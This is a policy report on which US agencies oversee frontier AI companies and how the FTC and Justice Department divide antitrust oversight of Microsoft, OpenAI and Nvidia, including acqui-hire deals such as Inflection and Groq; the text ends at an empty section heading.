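# Which US agencies oversee frontier AI companies, and what happens when the responsibility is divided

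## Who can oversee an AI company, and where the power comes from

Several US federal agencies oversee the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but none regulates them the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drug makers. Antitrust lawyers examine their market power, export officials look at where their chips go, the military reviews what it buys from them, and a small office tests what their models can do. Each works under its own law, and most of those laws are older than the industry.

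### The companies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. This definition is close to the one in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Under it, a model at the frontier this year may be well behind it next year. In this report, a frontier AI company is one that builds such models or supplies the chips or cloud computing they depend on. This is broader than common usage, in which "frontier developers" are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It includes suppliers because training a frontier model requires chips and data centers, and some of the government's firmest powers apply to the companies that provide them.

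OpenAI develops models and sells access to them through ChatGPT and through an API that lets other firms build products on them. The model, a very large set of numbers called weights, stays on servers, where it receives users' questions and sends back answers. An overseer of OpenAI mostly wants to know what a model can do and who will be able to use it.

Nvidia designs the chips that most developers use to train and run their models. A chip is a physical good with a buyer and a destination, so trade law applies more easily to Nvidia than to a company that sells access to its models over the internet.

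Microsoft is harder to classify because it sells software to offices and governments, rents out computing power through its cloud, and has invested heavily in OpenAI. It also builds its own models, so it is OpenAI's investor, supplier and competitor at once.

Officials do not classify these companies consistently. The Commerce Department's testing office signed an agreement with Microsoft as a model developer, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The White House's AI task force met six companies in December 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists Nvidia and OpenAI among them, but not Microsoft.

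### Where an agency's power comes from

Congress creates each federal agency by statute, and the statute sets what the agency may demand, from whom, and by what procedure. The agency has no general power to act in the public interest. If officials exceed their statutory powers, the company can sue and a court can set their action aside. Congress can also take powers back, move them to another agency, or abolish the agency (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

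The president can add to this only within limits. Some statutes give the president a power, which the president then delegates to a department. Treasury's sanctions officials, for example, use powers delegated under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A president can also direct agencies in how they use powers they already hold, but cannot use an executive order to create a legal duty for private companies without a statute or constitutional power behind it. Executive Order 14409, President Trump's June 2026 order on testing models before release, applies only "consistent with applicable law" and within the money Congress has appropriated (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

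As of December 2026, no federal statute covers frontier AI as such. GAO, the audit office of Congress, catalogued the AI requirements in federal laws, orders and guidance as of July 2025, but those requirements apply to the federal agencies themselves. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, included one enacted law in mid-June, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent.

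Congress did not fill this gap in the following months. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described legislators without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an appetite for AI regulation among the incoming members but noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the existing patchwork to outlast the elections and considers a federal standard only a possibility once Democrats take control of both chambers in January. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (compared in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the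 Frontier*, 2026).

Congress could rely on agencies' existing powers or create new ones for AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained. By default, it is relying on existing powers. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which export controls, voluntary tests and purchasing rules replace legislation and officials make decisions company by company.

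### Departments and commissions

An executive department, such as Justice, Defense, Commerce or Treasury, has a single head, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss at any time. Most of the offices that deal directly with AI models are part of a department. Commerce includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of Defense, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of Homeland Security.

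Independent commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), have several members who decide by vote, and the president's party usually holds only a bare majority of the seats. The FTC can write binding rules, judge cases in its own tribunal and sue in federal court. Congress designed such commissions to be somewhat independent of the White House, but since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 the president can remove FTC commissioners at will. Much of the remaining difference between a commission and a department is that a department's secretary can act without a vote.

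The officials with legal authority are also not always the ones with influence at a given moment. Axios reported that in June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent heard Amazon's concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, reportedly thought that Treasury had become too involved. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokesperson said that Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's part in the same episode is on the record. He signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic while the head of CAISI, which is also in the Commerce Department, was holding technical meetings in Washington. One Commerce office may therefore restrict a company's product while the company is cooperating with another.

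### Five kinds of power

An agency can oversee an AI company by demanding information, testing its systems, suing it, restricting its activities, or setting terms as a buyer. Most agencies have only one or two of these powers to any significant degree.

The FTC can demand information through a civil investigative demand, an enforceable order for documents or testimony similar to a subpoena. It can also open a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which requires companies to report on their business even if nobody has accused them of breaking the law. The SEC routinely receives information because companies with publicly traded shares must disclose material facts to investors. These powers only provide information, so an agency that learns of a danger needs another power to make a company change its conduct.

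Testing is the power that most directly addresses people's worries about frontier models, but it has the weakest legal basis. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's duties under the office's new name ("Super Intelligence" has been the administration's official term for all AI since September 2026). The office is to evaluate models, under voluntary agreements, for demonstrable risks such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The NSA takes part in classified tests of models' cyberattack and defense abilities. Neither can require a developer to hand over a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. Transformer's *Making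 CAISI the AI agency we need* discusses a bill to raise the office's funding to $20 million, but expresses doubt that funding alone would give it the authority it needs to do its job.

The Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC can sue an AI company, but they must identify a law it broke and prove the violation before a judge or, at the FTC, sometimes before the agency's own tribunal. This process is slow and mostly addresses past conduct, although a court can also forbid future conduct. It has the advantage of letting the company contest the evidence.

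To restrict is to forbid something unless the government permits it. BIS can require a license before goods or technology go abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how BIS can impose this requirement on one company immediately by sending an "is informed" letter, without the public notice and comment that precede an ordinary rule. BIS has previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Treasury can forbid dealings with foreign persons under sanctions. Both powers apply only when a transaction has a foreign element.

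As a buyer, the government can attach conditions to a purchase or take its business elsewhere, usually without accusing the seller of breaking any law. This gives it less influence when the purchase is a small share of the seller's revenue, as may be the case for a frontier developer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million. That is less than half of one percent of the company's annualized revenue, which it put above $47 billion by May 2026. A supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, can cost the supplier more than the contract itself. After the Defense Department announced one against Anthropic, some defense contractors reportedly stopped using its models too.

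Nine bodies hold most of the powers that bear on Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia.

| Body | Main legal authority | What it can compel | What it cannot compel | Chiefly reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | FTC Act; Clayton Act | Documents, testimony and reports; an end to unfair or deceptive conduct | Government approval before a model's release | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Justice Department | Sherman and Clayton Acts; criminal law | Documents and testimony | A change in conduct without a court | Nvidia |
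| BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A license before export | A license for sales to Americans at home | Nvidia |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Nothing | Access to a model | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| National Security Agency | Executive Order 14409 | Nothing from developers under the order | Submission of a model, or a delay | OpenAI |
| Defense Department | Procurement law, with two supply-chain statutes | Contract terms; removal of a product from its systems | Withdrawal from public sale | OpenAI, Microsoft |
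| CISA | Federal Information Security Modernization Act | Security measures at civilian agencies | Changes to a private company's product | Microsoft |
| Treasury | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A halt to dealings with sanctioned foreigners | Limits on a purely domestic release | All three, in dealings abroad |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities Act of 1933; Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Disclosure to investors | Safety tests | Microsoft, Nvidia |

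The last column shows each agency's main focus. For the two antitrust enforcers, it follows their 2024 agreement, which assigned Microsoft and OpenAI to the FTC and Nvidia to the Justice Department. The Justice Department can still prosecute any of the three companies for a crime. The SEC would have much more authority over OpenAI if the company sold shares to the public, which it was reportedly considering in June 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

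### Who can stop OpenAI from releasing a model?

Suppose OpenAI has finished a new model and someone in the government wants to keep it off the market. Which agency can act depends on the objection.

BIS handles the risk that foreign adversaries will use a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone until Commerce lifted the order on June 30. It is doubtful that the law reaches that far, because a foreign user receives the model's answers but never the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the legal backing for treating such access as an export is novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but also notes that the House passed a bill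 in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law does not plainly cover it.

If OpenAI misleads customers about what a model does, the FTC can sue for deception, most likely after the release. If OpenAI describes a dangerous model honestly, the FTC would have a much harder case, because it would have to argue that selling the model is an unfair practice. The Defense Department can keep a model it considers unreliable out of its own systems, but OpenAI can still release it to the public. The SEC could act on false statements to investors, but it has no authority over whether the model is safe to sell.

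The NSA handles concerns about a model's hacking ability, and its director can designate a model a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409. The order gives no one the power to block a release and disclaims any mandatory licensing. Even so, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing, meaning that companies wait for approval although no law requires it. The label seems fair, since Commerce had shown two weeks earlier that it was prepared to act against a competitor. But the government had only made a request, and if OpenAI had refused, officials would have needed a separate legal power, such as export control, to hold the model back.

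The danger might also be entirely domestic, if the model could help an American build a biological weapon or OpenAI could not control it reliably. CAISI could discover the weapons risk in its tests and warn the company and other agencies, but no federal agency has a clear power to forbid the release for either reason. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to create such a power, along with a duty of care for AI firms. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

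## Deciding which antitrust agency takes which company

In competition law, the problem is too many agencies. The Justice Department and the FTC can both investigate OpenAI, Microsoft or Nvidia for monopolizing a market, under nearly the same law. To avoid doing the work twice, they agree on which of them will investigate a matter through a procedure called clearance.

### Two enforcers for one body of law

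The Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws monopolization and conspiracies that restrain trade, and the Justice Department enforces it. Congress created the FTC in 1914, partly to supplement the department's work. Congress also thought an agency with broad powers to gather information would develop more flexible standards than the courts, according to the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Enforcement Institutions and Processes* (2007). The FTC's statute bans "unfair methods of competition", and the Supreme Court has held that every violation of the Sherman Act also violates that ban. Both agencies can challenge mergers under the Clayton Act.

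Only the Justice Department can prosecute antitrust crimes, and the FTC has limited authority over banks, airlines, telephone carriers and nonprofits. GAO's *DOJ and FTC Jurisdictions Overlap, but Conflicts are Infrequent* (2023) found that the two agencies' jurisdictions otherwise largely overlap.

### How clearance works

Companies planning a large merger must notify both the FTC and the Justice Department under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing the deal. If the FTC's staff want to investigate the merger, they search the clearance database for related matters the FTC has handled and send the Justice Department a clearance request. The department's liaison passes it to the relevant sections of the Antitrust Division, which either consent or ask for the matter themselves, normally within two business days. When the request comes from the Justice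 Department, the FTC consents automatically unless one of its teams responds by 4 p.m. on the next business day. The agencies use the same procedure when they want to investigate a company's conduct rather than a merger.

If both agencies want the matter, their staffs exchange memos describing their experience with the product, usually over the past seven years. Increasingly senior officials then try to settle the dispute, up to the head of the Antitrust Division and the chair of the FTC. Until the agencies settle it, neither asks the companies for confidential information.

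The expertise test works well for hospitals or beer, but less well for technology. GAO found that in fiscal year 2020 the two agencies reviewed equal numbers of transactions in internet service, web portals and data processing. The test also gives staff a reason to fight over investigations, because each one their agency gets counts as experience in the next dispute.

### The June 2024 agreement

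In early June 2024 the agencies reached a deal on AI under which the Justice Department would take the lead on Nvidia and the FTC on Microsoft and OpenAI. Google stayed with the Justice Department, which was already suing it. ABA Journal's *Regulators set the stage for AI antitrust battles* and Reuters' *Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI face potential US antitrust probes* each attributed the news to an anonymous source, so the deal's exact terms are not publicly known.

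The agreement ended what ABA Journal called a "long-running stalemate" over AI companies. The journal did not report when the stalemate began, but said it had limited the government's ability to respond while the industry was changing quickly. One change was that large companies were hiring startups' staff and licensing their technology without buying the startups. Around the time of the agreement, the FTC began investigating whether Microsoft had structured its $650 million arrangement with the AI company Inflection to avoid merger review. Microsoft said it had complied with the reporting rules.

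The agreement covers only competition. It did not decide who should check whether a model is safe, and it left the FTC's separate authority over deceptive practices unchanged. It also gave neither agency new powers, since clearance only settles which agency will use the powers both already have. But it split oversight of an industry that the FTC had been studying as a whole. Mintz's *FTC and DOJ Divide Responsibility over AI Antitrust Oversight* reported that Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, had described a review running from chips through cloud computing to models and applications. After June, antitrust oversight of chips fell largely to the DOJ.

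### The divisions of 2019 and 2002

The agencies had divided technology companies by name once before. In 2019 the FTC took Meta and Amazon and the Justice Department took Apple and Google, and each agency eventually sued both of its companies.

In 2002, FTC chairman Timothy Muris and Charles James, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, signed a *Memorandum of Agreement Between the Federal Trade Commission and the Antitrust Division* that assigned whole industries to one agency or the other. The FTC received industries including cars, pharmaceuticals, energy and computer hardware. The Justice Department's list included telecommunications, media, financial services and computer software. Applying this division today would roughly reverse the 2024 deal, putting Nvidia's chips under the FTC and Microsoft's and OpenAI's software under the Justice Department.

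The memorandum also set deadlines, not counting weekends and holidays. Each agency had 96 hours to state its claim in writing, and an agency that missed the deadline lost the matter. Senior officials had until the 144th hour to settle the dispute. The agency heads then had 48 hours to resolve it. After that, they could send it to a neutral expert, drawn by lot, who had another 48 hours to recommend an outcome. The process would take about ten working days.

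The 2002 clearance agreement between the Justice Department and the FTC lasted eleven weeks. Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the Justice Department's budget, objected to it, particularly to its treatment of media mergers. A compromise that would have given the FTC a third of cable mergers failed on May 17, according to The Rose Sheet's *FTC/DoJ clearance procedures* (2002). Three days later, James announced the department's withdrawal in *Statement by Charles A. James Regarding DOJ/FTC Clearance Agreement* (2002), citing "the prospect of budgetary consequences". He added that under the agreement investigations had begun within days and there had been no clearance disputes. He was defending his own policy, and eleven weeks is a short trial, but the Antitrust Modernization Commission later agreed that the agreement had sped up clearance.

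The new approach had also met opposition inside the FTC. Anthony (2002), in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony*, doubted that it made full use of the commission's experience and structure.

### What a dispute costs

The best figures on delay come from the campaign for the 2002 memorandum. In February of that year, the FTC (2002) reported on about 1,250 matters for which one or both agencies had sought clearance since October 1999. The agencies had formally contested 136 of them, and these disputes took an average of three and a half weeks to resolve. Another 164 matters took more than a week to clear without a formal dispute. Delays on these 300 matters totaled 4,521 business days, which the FTC described as more than 17 years, although many of the delays overlapped.

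| Period | Contested matters | Average time to resolve | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1982–1989 | 10 a year | Not given | Antitrust Modernization Commission |
| Fiscal 1990–2001 | 83 a year | Not given | Antitrust Modernization Commission |
| October 1999 to early 2002 | 136 in total | 3.5 weeks | FTC |
| About 2000–2006 | 297 mergers in total | 10.7 business days after filing | Antitrust Modernization Commission |
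| Fiscal 2003 | 56 | Not given | GAO |
| Fiscal 2016–2020 | 12 to 33 a year | Not given | GAO |

Some disputes last much longer than average. In 2002, business groups complained that the agencies had argued for five months over which of them should handle one energy merger, and for more than 14 months over which should investigate online music licensing.

Suppose two companies file for merger review on Monday, March 2, and both agencies ask for the matter that day. The 30-day period ends on Wednesday, April 1. Without a dispute, one agency would have the matter by March 5 and about four weeks to study it. In an average dispute, clearance takes 10.7 business days and comes on about March 17, when half of the period is gone. At the earlier average of three and a half weeks, or 17.8 business days, clearance comes on about March 26, and the agency has six days left.

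Six days may not be enough to decide whether a large merger is harmless. The agency can issue a second request, a demand for more information that pauses the waiting period until the companies comply and usually adds 30 days after that. The Antitrust Modernization Commission found that companies more commonly withdraw their filing and submit it again to avoid a second request. If they refile on April 1, the new period ends on May 1, so the agencies' disagreement over which of them should review the merger has delayed the companies by a month.

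Conduct investigations, such as those the 2024 deal covered, have no such deadline. A company under suspicion can carry on as before while the agencies argue over which of them will investigate, and if its conduct is illegal, it keeps harming customers and rivals in the meantime.

Disputes have become rarer. GAO found that they arose in less than 1 percent of reported mergers in four of the five years to 2020, and officials told GAO that they normally settle clearance in two or three days. GAO counted every matter that both agencies had asked for, so Truth on the Market's *Why Trump May Consolidate Federal Antitrust Enforcement* (2024) is not quite right to object that GAO counted only disputes that reached the agencies' leaders and so missed serious delays among staff. But GAO did not measure how long the disputes lasted, and it compared them with all reported mergers, most of which neither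 agency wants to investigate. In the early 2000s, more than 80 percent of reported mergers drew no clearance request from either agency. If that share still held in 2020, the year's 13 disputes would be about 4 percent of the mergers that at least one agency wanted to investigate. That is still a small share, but the disputed mergers are often among the largest, and frontier AI companies are the kind of target that both agencies want.

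In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission recommended a new agreement along the lines of the 2002 memorandum. It also asked Congress to require the agencies to decide, within about nine calendar days of filing, which of them would review each reported merger, with no penalty for missing the deadline. It would have accepted an arbitrator, a coin flip or taking turns to break deadlocks. In 2023, GAO found that the process still relied on an agreement between the agencies, last revised in 2016.

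### Who has which company in late 2026

The 2024 division still appears to hold for Nvidia. In September 2026 the Justice Department was investigating whether the company had structured a licensing deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). In October the department was also asking about Nvidia's almost $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*.

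There is less evidence for Microsoft and OpenAI. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI (FTC, 2025). In September 2026 news broke that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, expected the agency to demand information within weeks. The inquiry concerns potential harm to consumers, according to Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The FTC does not need clearance for consumer protection work, so the inquiry is consistent with the 2024 division but does not confirm it.

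For the same reason, the inquiry does not show that the FTC is responsible for antitrust matters involving Anthropic. The FTC would have a good claim to them, since its 2025 report also examined Amazon's and Google's investments in the company. The Justice Department could respond that it already handles antitrust matters involving Google.

| Company | Antitrust lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Justice Department | 2024 agreement; inquiries reported in September and October 2026 |
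| Google | Justice Department | 2019 division, unchanged in 2024 |
| Microsoft | FTC | 2024 agreement |
| OpenAI | FTC | 2024 agreement |
| Meta | FTC | 2019 division |
| Amazon | FTC | 2019 division |
| Anthropic | None reported | Consumer protection inquiry at the FTC |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | None reported | |

The 2019 entries predate the boom in generative AI, and neither agency has said whether they cover Meta's and Amazon's models. SpaceX may soon force a decision. In August 2026 it completed the regulatory steps for its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding company (SatNews, *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition*, 2026). In October Elon Musk suggested merging SpaceX with Tesla. A former Justice Department official told Gold (*SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, 2026) that the antitrust risks were real, although regulators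 tend to favor mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain.

### By company, by industry or by conduct

Dividing by company lets one agency's staff handle everything about a firm, which matters when the firm's businesses are connected. Under the 2002 list, by contrast, a complaint about Nvidia's chips would have gone to the FTC, while the Hugging Face purchase would probably have gone to the Justice Department as a software matter. But a list of companies doesn't determine which agency handles a company that is not on it, or a deal between two companies assigned to different agencies. If Nvidia wanted to buy part of OpenAI, both agencies could claim the case.

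An industry list covers companies that do not exist yet, and lawyers can read it in advance. The Antitrust Modernization Commission also thought it would remove the agencies' reason to open or prolong investigations just to build expertise for the next dispute. But industries merge, and even in 2002 the agencies needed a special committee for devices that were part computer and part telephone. The proposed SpaceX–Tesla merger would involve cars and rockets, which the 2002 list gave to the FTC, and satellite communications and software, which it gave to the Justice Department. Under the memorandum, the agency responsible for the largest market raising a competitive concern would generally take such a case. A member of Congress can also attack a published list, as Hollings did.

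The agencies could also divide cases by conduct, with one taking mergers and the other taking abuses of market power. Criminal cases already always go to the Justice Department. Dividing the rest by conduct would let each staff specialize in one kind of case and apply one standard to every company. The FTC has examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection and the Justice Department is examining Nvidia's with Groq, although both deals raise the question of when a license amounts to a merger. However, under a division by conduct, the agencies would fight over that question because the answer would decide which of them had jurisdiction. A company's acquisitions and contracts may also be parts of one strategy, and both agencies would then need the same documents.

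Assigning companies to agencies by name seems the most workable of the three approaches for a handful of very large companies. It would work better with a published rule for which agency takes new companies by default, and a deadline for settling disputes. The 2024 deal is not known to have either.

### One enforcer or two

Merging the agencies would end clearance disputes. This is one of the main arguments for the One Agency Act, which would move the FTC's antitrust staff, funding and cases to the Justice Department. *The One Agency Act*, a summary from Rep. Mike Johnson's office, makes the argument explicitly. Another argument is consistency, since a company's odds could depend on which agency had won clearance. In 2007, the Justice Department usually sought a permanent injunction against a merger and accepted the court's answer, while the FTC sought only a preliminary injunction, arguably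 under an easier standard, and could continue the case before its own tribunal if it lost. The agencies have also opposed each other in court, most notably in 2019, when the Justice Department filed against the FTC's case over Qualcomm's licensing of chip technology. This is rare, however, and GAO found two such cases among 420 filings over two decades.

The Antitrust Modernization Commission thought a single agency would generally be better but still recommended keeping both. It found little duplicated work, expected the disruption of combining the agencies to outweigh the gains, and saw no consensus on which one should remain. Three of its members disagreed and would have given all antitrust enforcement to the Justice Department.

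A second enforcer might also take up a case that the first does not want. This benefit is limited because the agency that gives up a matter in clearance rarely interferes afterward, and it is smaller now that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The FTC's other traditional advantage, deliberation among several members, has weakened too. The law sets no minimum number of commissioners for major decisions, so one can act alone, as Senator Curtis's office points out in *Federal Trade Commission Governance Reform Act* (2026), a summary of a bill that would set the minimum at three. The FTC still adds a separate staff and legal tools that the Justice Department lacks, including its own tribunal and Section 6(b) studies.

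Clearance delays alone are a weak reason to merge the agencies, since a binding deadline would fix most of them with far less disruption. Congress has done neither. In 2025 the House Judiciary Committee added a provision to a budget package that would have moved the FTC's antitrust work to the Justice Department, as Godoy reported for Reuters, but it was removed a few days later, according to Steptoe's *two agencies are better than one*. PolicySoup's *One Agency Act* lists the Senate version, introduced in March 2025, as still in committee. Even if it passed, OpenAI would still answer to both agencies, because the FTC would keep its consumer protection work.

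## Investigating competition at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia

By December 2026, neither agency was known to have brought an AI competition case against Microsoft, OpenAI or Nvidia. Both had opened inquiries, but the public knows about most of them only from press reports that cite unnamed sources. The statutes require different proof, so whether an inquiry could lead to a case depends partly on which statute the agency uses.

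### What each law requires

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the government must prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals. A company may lawfully gain a monopoly through a better product, business skill or luck. Diana Moss of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, told GZERO Media that for Nvidia "the key question is about the pathway to success".

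The market can also change before the case ends. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 and lost in November 2025, because the judge found that TikTok and YouTube had become competitors and that Meta no longer had a monopoly, if it ever had one. An AI company's lead could easily disappear in five years too.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying stock or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The government needs to show only that harm is likely, and it can sue before or after the deal closes. The section covers minority stakes, with an exemption for shares bought solely as an investment.

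Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition. The FTC has long argued that this ban covers some conduct that the Sherman and Clayton Acts permit, but it has rarely won in court on that argument alone. The usual penalty for violating Section 5 is an order to stop the conduct.

In 2026, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the agencies of deals worth more than $133.9 million, subject to exemptions and, for the smaller of these deals, to tests of the companies' size. Notification doesn't affect whether a deal is legal, and the agencies can challenge one that nobody had to report. But notification gives them documents and a waiting period before the companies combine.

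### The study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC opened a Section 6(b) study, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, and ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to answer questions about their partnerships. The FTC published its staff's findings a year later. By then Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic.

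The staff found that the cloud companies received equity and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion and the developer must spend $600 million of it on that company's servers. The investor gets $600 million back as sales, and other cloud companies can't compete for that business.

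The cloud companies also obtained some exclusivity and the right to be consulted on certain decisions, and in some cases to control them. The staff worried that such deals could leave other startups short of computing power and engineers, make it expensive for a developer to switch cloud providers, and give the investor confidential information about a competitor. They did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

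Microsoft and OpenAI have since changed their terms without any order from the FTC. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and took a stake of about 27 percent. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The new terms weakened Microsoft's exclusivity but greatly increased OpenAI's spending commitment, so they eased only some of the FTC staff's concerns.

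### The wider Microsoft inquiry

In November 2024, news outlets reported that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing, security products and AI. Competitors had complained that Microsoft's license terms made it more expensive to run its software on other companies' clouds. The investigation continued after the change of administration, and in February 2026 the FTC was reportedly sending civil investigative demands to Microsoft's competitors. The FTC has not announced a complaint.

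Much of this inquiry concerns office software and servers, where Microsoft was strong long before it invested in OpenAI. The part about AI concerns whether Microsoft uses that position to sell its AI assistant, Copilot. There is no comparable public sign of a competition investigation aimed at OpenAI itself. The 6(b) study included OpenAI, and the FTC's other known inquiries into the company concern consumer protection.

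### How Microsoft hired Inflection's staff without buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and some of its staff to lead its Copilot work. McGraw Hill's *DOJ and FTC Pursue Antitrust Investigation of OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia* reports that Microsoft called the move a hiring decision. Press reports at the time said that about $620 million of Microsoft's $650 million payment was for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection stayed in business as a separate company.

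If Microsoft had bought Inflection outright for the same $650 million, the companies would have had to notify the government before closing. The notification threshold in 2024 was $119.5 million, and deals above $478 million required a filing whatever the companies' size. If they had filed on March 19, the day Microsoft announced the hiring, they could not have closed before April 18. The FTC could have extended the wait with a second request and, if it thought the purchase was harmful, asked a court to stop it.

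With a license and job offers, Microsoft could go ahead immediately. Under the notification rules, an exclusive license can count as buying an asset, but a non-exclusive license generally does not, and neither does hiring people. News of the FTC's inquiry came on June 6, 79 days after the announcement. By then the agency had much less left to preserve, because a court can order a company to sell a subsidiary but cannot order engineers to return to their old employer.

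Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the same deal was a merger, because Microsoft had acquired a team and its know-how, but cleared it as unlikely to harm competition. The FTC might have reached the same result, so Microsoft may have avoided only delay. The FTC has not said how its inquiry ended.

### Groq and other license-and-hire deals

Nvidia used the same structure on a much larger scale in December 2025 with Groq, a startup that designs chips for inference (running trained models). Nvidia described the deal to investors as a "non-exclusive licensing agreement". Press accounts put its value at $17 billion or $20 billion. Groq's founder and several other executives moved to Nvidia, and the companies did not file for merger review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*.

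The Justice Department opened an inquiry shortly after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026), a violation would probably be hard to prove, because the usual antitrust question is whether a company has come under new control, and a license without exclusive rights does not bring that about. However, if companies choose a structure to escape notification, an anti-avoidance provision in the notification rules lets the agencies disregard that structure and apply the rules to the substance of the deal. The most important evidence would then be evidence of purpose, such as internal messages weighing a purchase against a license.

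In its quarterly report for the period to July 26, Nvidia (2026) listed $986 million connected with the Groq license as "accrued purchase consideration". The label slightly supports the department if it argues that the deal was a purchase, but it would not settle the question because accountants and antitrust lawyers define a purchase differently.

The penalty would probably be small. Investigators could seek a fine but probably would not try to reverse the deal, and they had reached no conclusion by September 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed by PYMNTS. The maximum fine for failing to notify is a little over $53,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year. That is roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia reportedly paid, so a company that expected a long review could decide to risk the fine instead.

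| Deal | Announced | Reported value | Agency reported to be examining it | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | FTC | None |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Justice Department | None |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | None reported | None |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | Justice Department | Inquiry open in September 2026 |
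| Nvidia and Poolside | 2026 | $6 billion | None reported | None |

US agencies have therefore treated the later deals much like Inflection's. They asked questions after the staff had moved and are not known to have reversed any of the deals. The deals now draw more political attention. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced on January 16, 2026 that the commission would investigate such hiring deals by large technology companies, as Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) noted in a letter urging both agencies not to let the companies avoid the usual reviews. In March, Senators Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia for more information about Groq. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026) quoted them as saying the deal appeared structured "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators".

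### The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia

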